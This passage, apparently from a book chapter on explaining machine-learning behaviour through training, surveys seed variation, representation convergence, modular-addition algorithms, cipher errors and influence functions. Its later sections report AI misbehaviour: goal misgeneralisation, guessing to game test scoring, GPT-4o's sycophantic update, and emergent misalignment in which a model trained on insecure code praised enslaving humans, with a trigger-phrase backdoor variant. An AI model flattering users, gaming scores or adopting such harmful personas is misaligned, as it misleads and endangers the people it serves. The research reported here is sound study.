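McCoy and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated all of pre-training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average scores were similar across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, where the loss jumped during training and performance was worse.

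The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means two models always give the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. For models trained with different seeds, κ was about 0.5 for most of training. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as it would be for random guesses among four options, two such models give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. The recipe therefore explains a model's accuracy much better than it explains which questions the model gets right.

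Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities across five seeds of the same models. Early on, the models became more alike because they all learned how common each word is. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, they grew apart as they began to use context, although all of them were getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

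This last phase suggests that scale makes the seed matter less. But the models agreed mainly on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". They disagreed more on rare words after training than before it. This gives a bank only limited reassurance, because an unusual work history is more like a rare word than a common one.

The seed still matters when developers adapt newer models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes researchers who had been comparing recipes on the assumption that the same recipe would give the same score twice. When they reran one recipe with only the seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote.

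*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) examines how evenly language models adapted to process speech serve different groups, such as speakers with different accents. With 460 hours of training recordings, the results varied more between random seeds than between levels of compression in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, this was true in only 6 of 30. However, the variation between seeds grew by 37 percent when the training data increased from 100 hours to 460.

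None of these studies involved pre-training a model as large as the bank's more than once. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained a model with 7 billion parameters ten times but hadn't released the checkpoints. The figures for small models may not hold at a hundred billion parameters.

### Whether models converge

There is also evidence that models become alike even when their recipes differ. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations (the lists of numbers a network computes internally for its inputs) approach a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learned from text and another from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

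Their main test uses a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, a researcher finds the ten other pictures whose representations in a vision model are closest to its own. The researcher then finds the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in a language model, and counts how many belong to the same ten pictures. With 1,024 pictures, about 1 percent would match if the models were unrelated. Huh and colleagues found more overlap with more capable language models. Global measures, which compare all the distances at once, also went up.

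Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models can look alike for uninteresting reasons. When a representation contains many numbers and the models are compared on few pictures, a global measure of similarity gives even unrelated models a high score. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match.

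To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the entire comparison many times. They took the score that shuffled data exceed only about 5 percent of the time as a threshold, and calculated:

calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

with zero as the minimum. If two models score 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

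Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between one common global measure and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap between nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. So better models increasingly place the same things close to each other, but there is little evidence that the distances match. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker version the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

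*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) supports them. It counted neighbours as matching only if their distances also nearly matched, and about 5 percent of the original agreement remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' theoretical argument implies that distances should match, which their main measure does not test.

This convergence helps to explain abilities. If models with very different recipes all place "laid off" near "unemployed", the likely reason is something they share, such as data about the same world, so the similarity can't be credited to what is special about one developer's recipe.

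Two models that represent concepts in the same way may still use those representations differently. Both could place "career break" close to "unemployed", for example, while only one uses either as grounds for refusing a loan.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers can examine the whole mechanism of a network that does modular addition, but they still disagree about whether such networks learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "clock" to the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had described, and reported that some networks use a different method, the "pizza".

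A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and all three halfway points lie on the line from 2 to 8. The network can therefore find the answer from the line the point falls on, which is like identifying a slice of pizza. This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the one between 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. Networks get around this by using several circles, on which different numbers are opposite. A pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined got 32.8 percent of its answers right with one circle, 91.4 percent with three, and 100 percent when complete.

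A person who saw only the answers couldn't tell a clock from a pizza. The scores behind them do differ. For a candidate answer c, with w as the angle between neighbouring numbers, a single circle gives:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a pizza network less confident when a and b are nearly opposite.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how far each network could adjust its attention, meaning how much it draws from each input. Networks with nearly fixed attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with freely adjustable attention mostly learned the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more adjustable attention before most of them learned the clock. By the probability test, the architecture therefore explains why a network learns the clock rather than the pizza.

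But clocks and pizzas may differ less than they seemed to. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone. Each frequency in the networks similarly favours a group of candidate answers, though less sharply, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share.

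Later that year, many of the same researchers re-examined a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They studied all the neurons that use the same frequency as a group, rather than one at a time, and found that these groups formed the same flat disc in both networks. They conclude that the clock, though possible in theory, doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, Nanda and colleagues' account of how the network combines the two numbers also needs correcting, though their account of the frequencies does not. They did find a different shape in networks that keep the two numbers separate at the start instead of adding them.

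Whether these networks behave alike therefore depends on how finely one describes them:

| Level of description | Are the networks alike? |
| --- | --- |
| Answers | Yes, all of them are correct |
| Abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How the two numbers are combined | Disputed |
| Which frequencies they use | No, these vary with the seed |
| Individual weights | No |

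The probability test gives a different result at each level. A modulus of 113 allows 56 different frequencies. If a network uses five of them at random, frequency 35 will appear in about 9 percent of runs, and almost no change to the recipe would alter that. The recipe can explain why the network uses circles, but not why it uses frequency 35. The same distinction matters when a developer claims that the recipe explains the bank's model. The recipe might explain why the model takes work history into account without explaining why it counts a fourteen-month gap more heavily than a large loan.

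### Learned goals

People often describe a model trained by reinforcement learning in terms of its reward, and might say that it "wants" high ratings because high ratings earned it rewards. A learned goal can be defined more modestly as a tendency to act in whatever way brings about a certain outcome across many situations. But one reward can fit several such goals.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported an experiment with a video game in which a network earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so going to the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the network often ran straight past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles, but its goal wasn't the one the reward suggested. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

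We therefore can't tell a network's goal from the reward alone, but the rest of the recipe can help. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, networks were more likely to go to it. The reward was the same in both recipes, so the placement of the coins explains the difference.

Alex Turner made a more general argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In its simplest form, the update in reinforcement learning is:

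new weights = old weights + learning rate × reward × gradient of log P(action)

The reward determines how much each update raises the probability of an action. Turner argues that it can shape the network this way without the network coming to pursue the reward, or even represent it. Similarly, a dog that gets biscuits for sitting may develop a habit of sitting rather than a plan to maximise biscuits.

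A very capable model might work out how its training operates and aim for reward itself, because that would also score well on every training task. Turner's argument doesn't exclude this, but it does mean that pursuing reward is only one of the goals that fit the training, so anyone who attributes that goal to a model needs further evidence.

The developer can better reply that training is more likely to reach some of the solutions that fit the data than others. This tendency comes from the architecture and the learning rule, and researchers call it inductive bias. In the two-parameter network, adding weight decay shrinks the difference between the parameters at every step, so both end up near 1.5 wherever they start. For the inputs 2 and 0, the output is then about 3 with any seed, so the recipe explains the result even though the data are as ambiguous as before.

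The strength of this effect varies in practice. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained six types of network, 100 times each, on data that fitted two different grammatical rules. Some types learned the same rule nearly every time. In other types, some runs strongly favoured one rule and some the other.

The reply thus works for some recipes but not others, and only repeated training shows which. A developer who finds that a model has a certain goal and then says inductive bias must have favoured it is only restating the result. McCoy and colleagues suggest making the outcome more predictable by using networks with stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more of the cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

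### What one training run can support

The developer of the bank's model probably trained it only once. If a share p of all seeds would produce a model that marks down gaps, a single run has probability p of producing one. Getting such a model in one run is unsurprising if p is 0.9 and still possible if p is 0.2. By the usual statistical standard, this result rules out only values of p below 0.05. The developer also has no run with a different recipe to compare it with.

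The developer could get some of the missing evidence more cheaply by training small models with many seeds, with and without the career advice. In *PolyPythias*, several measures of what the models' internal representations contain developed in very similar ways at every size, which gives some reason to think that results from small models apply to larger ones. But the two runs that went wrong were both at the largest size, 410 million parameters, so small models may not show every problem. Even that size is over 200 times smaller than a model with a hundred billion parameters.

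The developer can also afford to repeat only the fine-tuning from the same base model, which tests the model at full size. If 9 of 10 versions fine-tuned with certain examples mark down gaps, and 1 of 10 versions fine-tuned without those examples does, the developer can say that the examples explain the tendency, given this base model. The test wouldn't show what would have happened with a base model trained from another seed.

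Without such experiments, the developer can tentatively credit the recipe with the model's low loss and general abilities. When van der Wal and colleagues repeated the pre-training of small models, the results varied little between seeds in all but two of the fifty runs. Fine-tuning can be less stable, as the larger BERT showed. The developer can say only that the recipe allowed the tendency to mark down gaps and that this run produced it. The bank can still test the finished model for the tendency without extra training runs. It uses the same weights for every loan applicant, so a tendency that arose by chance affects applicants as much as one the recipe made inevitable.

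## Explaining a model's tendencies by what it was trained to do

The developer can't show that its training procedure made the tendency to mark down gaps likely. Researchers have a much better case for a few other tendencies. They predicted from the training objective where a language model would do badly, then tested the prediction.

### Failures that follow from predicting text

A shift cipher replaces every letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". A person who can undo a shift of 1 can also undo a shift of 2, and the same steps work whether the hidden message is ordinary or bizarre. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that both the size of the shift and the wording of the message would matter to a language model, because engineers had trained it mainly to predict the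 next word of internet text. (McCoy had also led the experiment with 100 copies of BERT.)

This approach comes from cognitive science, where researchers try to understand intelligent systems through the problems those systems developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, so one would expect them to have a good memory for places. In tests they do better than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on stored seeds.

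The prediction about wording comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text. The second is how common such a message is in general. Only one message fits a given code exactly, so the second factor makes no difference for a perfect decoder. But a network has probably learned the first factor imperfectly, so several candidates remain plausible. In an invented example, the correct message is an odd sentence with a fit of 0.9, and a wrong but ordinary sentence has a fit of 0.05. If the ordinary sentence is 100 times more common, multiplying the two factors favours it by 5 to 0.9. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's behaviour should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

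The prediction about shifts rests on the fact that networks usually do better at tasks that appear more often in training. On the internet, people mostly use shifts of 13, to hide spoilers; 3, because Julius Caesar used it; or 1, because it is the obvious first example.

The models of the time did what the argument implied. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It managed at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3 percent with any of the other shifts. With the shift fixed at 13, its accuracy was 51 percent for ordinary sentences and 13 percent for improbable strings of words. Other tasks gave similar results:

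| More common version | Less common version | GPT-4's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% and 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% and 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% and 32% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | Sort them in ascending order | 80% and 82% |

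The last two rows are the most informative because they are evidence against the idea that sorting backwards is just harder. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while descending order appeared only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. The difference in accuracy also nearly disappeared between descending and ascending order.

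One result doesn't fit this explanation so well. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mixture of documents. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published the text.

The experiments also compared tasks that people had already made common or rare, and common tasks may differ from rare ones in other ways. To rule out those differences, researchers have to set the frequency themselves. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes models of several sizes trained on data that contained an artificial task at controlled frequencies. Wider models could learn rarer tasks, and models better represented the features a task needed when it appeared more often.

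*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports a finer test on a small model, GPT-2. People say "she donated the painting to the museum" and rarely "she donated the museum the painting". According to one theory, the unusual form sounds wrong because people hear the usual one so often. For ten verbs, the researchers made the usual form three times as frequent, the two forms equally frequent, or the unusual form three times as frequent. They gave ten other verbs balanced data and repeated everything with five seeds. If the model only tracked frequency, the first and third changes should have had equal and opposite effects. The effects were unequal, as the theory had predicted. The researchers changed one part of the training and had said beforehand what should follow.

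### Later tests of the same idea

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, with reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that its accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how probable the message was, ranging from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. How common the task was mattered much less than for earlier models. For example, o1 got 100 percent of acronyms right using first letters and 99.9 percent using second letters, though it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters. On harder sorting and cipher tasks, o1 again did better on the common versions.

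The o1 result is weaker evidence than the original experiment, because McCoy and colleagues could have credited either outcome to one of o1's two kinds of training. Before the test, they thought that training for reasoning might remove the old pattern, but also that the pattern might persist because o1 had probably had a lot of next-word training too. They sensibly conclude that an analysis of a model has to cover every kind of training it went through, but with several kinds it is harder to predict which will have the strongest effect.

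*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) examines how common answers displace correct ones in one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Asked to decode "jogjefm" with a shift of 1, the model worked out all seven letters of "infidel" correctly and then wrote "infield". Adding an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge improved its results considerably on some tasks. So did lightly fine-tuning particular layers, even for answers that were not in the fine-tuning examples. After the fine-tuning, the model's errors no longer depended on how common the answer was. The model seems to have computed what it needed for the right answer, but its learned preference for common text then changed the output. The training objective gives a reason to expect errors like this, but researchers had to work on the network itself to find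 that the decoding was intact.

Knowing the training objective also isn't enough to predict a given model's preferences. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, yet every model clearly favoured some shifts, and each had its own pattern. All three had learned to predict text, so that objective alone can't explain their differences.

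GPT-4 and o1 are now old models, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. A model that writes and runs a short program can decode any shift equally well, and a model that gets every shift right shows no difference between common and uncommon ones. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a prompting method that generates instructions spelling out a strategy, and the method raised accuracy most on the uncommon shifts. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some cases are harder for language models than others, and none of this refutes that. But the claim has to be tested again on tasks where newer models still make mistakes.

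### Confident false answers

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. People call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain them in two parts, one for each stage of training.

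The first part shows why a base model would make such errors even if all its training text were true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a birthday missing from the text from other people's birthdays. But a model that fits the text well has learned that a date comes next, so it produces one, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an old idea of Alan Turing's. The share of a sample that consists of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20 percent of further ones would concern people whose birthdays the text doesn't give. For birthdays, the bound is:

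error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. When N is a billion, the two middle terms come to about 0.01, so a model with δ near zero must get at least 19 percent wrong. When N is a million, the bound is about 8 percent.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why δ should be small. If it were large, multiplying some of the model's probabilities by a constant would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large and it would model the text poorly. This explanation of a model's behaviour is unusual in spelling out every step, from the loss that training minimises, to the fit of the probabilities, to the rate of false answers.

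The proof treats each fact as random and assumes there is only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't cover all false answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, but a reasoning model from the same company counts such letters reliably. The training text presumably didn't cause the error, since the two models probably had similar data.

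The second part of the explanation covers why hallucinations survive post-training. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is always at least as good. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined were graded this way.

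They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. Guessing then earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so "I don't know" is better. An answer with an 80 percent chance has an expected score of 0.2, so it is better to answer.

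| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The arithmetic correctly shows which behaviour would score best, but it doesn't show that the scores caused the behaviour. For that, developers would have to train models towards such tests or choose between models by their results, which very likely happens to some extent. Training two models that differ only in the penalty would show directly how much this matters, but Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives instead. The scoring also explains guessing better than it explains the confident tone. "I don't know" scores nothing, but a grader who checks only the date would presumably also accept "probably 3 July".

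*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a different account, closer to the explanation of the cipher errors. When one of two candidate answers is more frequent in the training text, a model may output it even though the prompt supports the other. Both accounts can be true, because missing information explains a false birthday and frequency explains why a model might fail to use a fact stated in the prompt. Neither explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July on its first attempt and 15 June on its second.

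### A reward that favoured flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI published its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including changes to how feedback, memory and newer data were used. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

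An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on users' clicks gives them 0.3 and 0.95. If clicks count for 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.67. If they count for 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66, and training starts to favour flattery even if nobody wanted it to.

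OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. It recognised the problem after two days of watching how people used the new version. On the Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm, and on the Monday it began restoring the earlier model.

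Restoring the earlier model confirmed that the update was responsible, but OpenAI had undone all the changes at once, so this couldn't show which of them mattered. To test the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without that reward. It calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. Changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately beforehand, which suggests that the problem may have come from the combination.

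The account explains why this version flattered people more than the previous one. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o flattered people at all, a risk OpenAI had been discussing for some time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had designed the model's personality to be useful and supportive, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects.

### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

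OpenAI had a plausible story about its update but no experiment that singled out a cause. Researchers studying emergent misalignment had such an experiment but could not readily explain its result. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant writes code with a security hole without telling them. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a wider set of questions, about 6 percent were harmful. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

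They also trained models for comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | Broadly harmful answers? |
| --- | --- |
| Insecure code, with no reason given | Yes |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a class on computer security | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase | Yes, but only with the phrase |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the Qwen models, which write code.

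Training on insecure code explained why this model gave harmful answers and the original didn't. The comparison with secure code is the kind of controlled change that was missing from OpenAI's account of flattery. But the explanation was slightly wrong, because the model stayed harmless when it was trained on the same insecure code written for users who had requested it for a security class. The harmful answers depended on the assistant writing insecure code for someone who hadn't asked for it and didn't know it was insecure.

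It also left out the most surprising part, which was why a model trained to write insecure code would then praise the enslavement of humanity. Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, and other researchers they surveyed before publication hadn't expected it either. The training objective was to imitate the examples, and a model could have done that perfectly well by writing insecure code and otherwise behaving normally. According to this account, the training caused the behaviour, but nothing was known about how.

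Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later compared the internal activity of models before and after such fine-tuning, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that fine-tuning increased the activity of a feature which, in ordinary text, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in a normal model made it give harmful answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers rarer. So a better explanation is that pre-training had already taught the model to imitate bad characters, and fine-tuning on code that deceives its user made the model more likely to do so everywhere.

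This leaves the question of why training didn't find the narrow solution. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty to the loss to keep the harm from spreading to other topics. The broadly harmful solution fitted the same data with a smaller change to the weights, and it was more stable when they changed the weights at random. If that holds more widely, it is an example of inductive bias that researchers have measured rather than assumed.

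*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead interprets the effect as damage to the model's earlier safety training. But Wang and colleagues also saw the effect in models without safety training, so such damage can't be the whole explanation.

### When an appeal to training explains a tendency

These cases differ in whether anyone predicted the tendency, whether anyone changed one part of the training procedure to test its effect, and whether anyone could explain how the objective leads to the behaviour.

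| Tendency | Predicted in advance? | Controlled change of the recipe? | Link from training to behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on rare ciphers | Yes | Not for GPT-4; similar tests on other models | Yes |
| False birthdays | The errors were known, but the bound on their rate was new | No | Yes, with a proof for pre-training |
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | Only of all the changes together | Plausible but untested |
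| Harm after insecure code | No | Yes | Only later, and only in part |

A controlled change to the training procedure is the best evidence that some part of it caused a tendency. But we can know the cause without knowing why it had that effect, as the insecure code experiment shows. A stated link between the training and the tendency would explain why, but it is easy to invent one afterwards. Committing to a prediction beforehand helps because the link can't then be adjusted to fit the result. Prediction isn't strictly necessary for establishing a cause, since nobody predicted emergent misalignment and the controls still established that the data caused it.

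The idea that the bank's model learned from career advice to mark down employment gaps is a link of this kind, but a weak one, because the developer could have explained the opposite tendency in the same way. If the model had been lenient about gaps, the developer could have pointed to all the articles that say employers shouldn't hold parental leave or illness against anyone.

The developer can make the claim easier to refute without retraining anything. If the model picked up its tendency from career advice, it should treat unexplained gaps more harshly than gaps for parental leave, because such advice warns against the first and usually excuses the second. The bank could put both kinds of gap into otherwise identical files and compare the probabilities of refusal. Finding no difference would count against the explanation. A difference in the predicted direction would support it, though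 other explanations might predict the same thing. Only models trained without the career advice could show that the advice was needed.

### "It is only a next-word predictor"

Some people draw a much larger conclusion from the training objective. The bank's staff might tell Ms A that the model didn't judge her application, because it only predicts the next word. As an argument, this says:

- The developer trained the model to predict the next word.
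- So predicting the next word is all that the model does.
- Something that only predicts words doesn't reason about or assess anything.
- So the model didn't assess Ms A's application.

The premise that models are trained to predict text is true of base models but incomplete for most models that people use, which are also trained with reinforcement learning. This makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether or not they were likely continuations of internet text. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer just estimate what comes next in existing text.

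The step from the training to "all that the model does" is the weakest. Stephen Downes, Patrick Forber and Alex Grzankowski criticise it in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). They compare it with the view that living things are just vehicles for copying genes. Even if natural selection favours whatever copies genes well, a biologist who says only this misses many good explanations of how animals develop and behave.

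Downes and colleagues also ask why we should describe a language model only as predicting words. A critic could say that it doesn't predict words and only does arithmetic. If we reject that description because the training objective concerns words, we have accepted that a higher-level description can be correct. We then need a reason to reject even higher-level descriptions, such as "summarises contracts".

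Predicting the next word is also less limiting than it sounds. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out that generating a document word by word is statistically equivalent to generating it as a whole. It adds that if some test can distinguish a model's longer passages from real ones, the model's next-word predictions can be improved. So if a model kept contradicting what it had written three sentences earlier, its loss could still be reduced. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about hallucinations. Their proof applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, and they consider producing one word at a time no more significant in a model than in a human speaker.

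People have to look inside a particular model to find out whether it reasons, because none of this shows that it does. Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that such research has made it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns. They point to models that form internal features for things, connect them with facts, and sometimes replace memorised answers with a compact procedure, as the network that adds by rotating does. They count these as forms of understanding, but note that models also use many different mechanisms side by side, which people apparently don't. Someone who disagrees about the word "understanding" can still accept that "it predicts the next word" doesn't describe these mechanisms.

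The description may not cover the whole system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that a language model is a next-token predictor at the level of mechanism, but notes that its tokens can be commands to other software, whose results are then added to the prompt. One such system, which could query genetic databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without these tools scored between 0 and 0.44. An explanation of this difference has to mention the databases.

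*Embers of Autoregression* starts from the same fact about training but doesn't need the word "only". The paper would describe GPT-4 as a next-word predictor that people use to solve maths problems, and it states that it isn't claiming GPT-4 can't solve them. This is why it could derive a testable prediction, such as that a shift of 2 would be harder than a shift of 3. The bank's staff can't derive anything about Ms A from their version, because it would apply equally to a model that approved her.

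## Whether a single output can be traced to its training data

Ms A asked why the model refused her rather than approving her. Her file and the finished weights determine the probability of "refuse", but the training data helped determine the weights. If the developer could find the documents that raised this probability, it would have an origin explanation of a single output. Pfahler and Morik (2022), in *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process*, argue that to explain a network's decisions, we should ask why the model *learned* to compute an output, and not only why it computed it. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output.

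### Removing a document and training again

The ideal test is to remove one document from the training data, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and give it Ms A's file. If the probability of "refuse" falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the document contributed 0.05. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls this the gold standard but infeasible. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 200 chip-years to train on 15 trillion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, there are 15 billion of them, and testing them all would take three trillion chip-years.

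Even with unlimited computing power, the test could give the wrong impression. Suppose two documents contain the same warning about gaps in employment, and the model needs only one of them to learn it:

| Documents in the training data | Probability of "refuse" |
| --- | --- |
| Both | 0.7 |
| Only the first | 0.7 |
| Only the second | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.4 |

Suppose two training documents together raise the probability of an output by 0.3, but removing either one alone changes nothing. A test that removes one document at a time then attributes no effect to either. Averaging a document's effect over all possible subsets of the data would attribute 0.15 to each, but the number of subsets doubles with every additional document.

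An approach called datamodels takes less compute. It trains many models on random subsets of the training data, then fits a weighted sum that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that each example's weight in this sum is its estimated influence. This still takes far too many training runs for a large language model.

Pfahler and Morik avoid retraining by saving every update to the network's weights. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of these updates, and each update came from known training examples. This lets Pfahler and Morik split what a layer computes for a given input into contributions from individual examples.

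The ledger doesn't show, however, what would have happened without an example. In the one-parameter network from the first section, the first step moved θ from 1 to 2.6 and the second moved it to 2.92, so the ledger lists changes of 1.6 and 0.32. If the engineer had skipped the first step, the second would have moved θ from 1 to 2.6. Skipping the first step would therefore have lowered the final value of θ by only 0.32, because the second step would have been larger.

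### Influence functions

Influence functions are a way to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Let z be a training example, L(z) the loss on it, and f whatever we want to measure about the output, such as the log-probability of "refuse". Then:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

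With this sign convention, a positive influence means giving z more weight in training would raise f. With N training examples, adding another copy of z changes f by about influence/N, and removing z changes it by about −influence/N.

Reading from the right, ∇L(z, θ) measures how the loss on z would change with each weight. Its negative is the direction in which training on z would push the weights. H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the average training loss for every pair of weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns that push into a movement, which is small where the curvature is high because moving the weights there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. ∇f(θ) measures how much f changes when the weights move.

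A simple numerical example is a network that multiplies its input by a single parameter θ. It has four training examples, all with input 1, and their correct outputs are 2, 3, 3 and 4. The average squared error is lowest at θ = 3, where its curvature is 2. A user enters 2 and gets 6. How much did the example with correct output 4 contribute to that output?

- The output is 2θ, so ∇f = 2.
- The error on this example is 3 − 4 = −1, so ∇L = 2 × (−1) = −2.
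- The influence is −(2 × ½ × (−2)) = 2.

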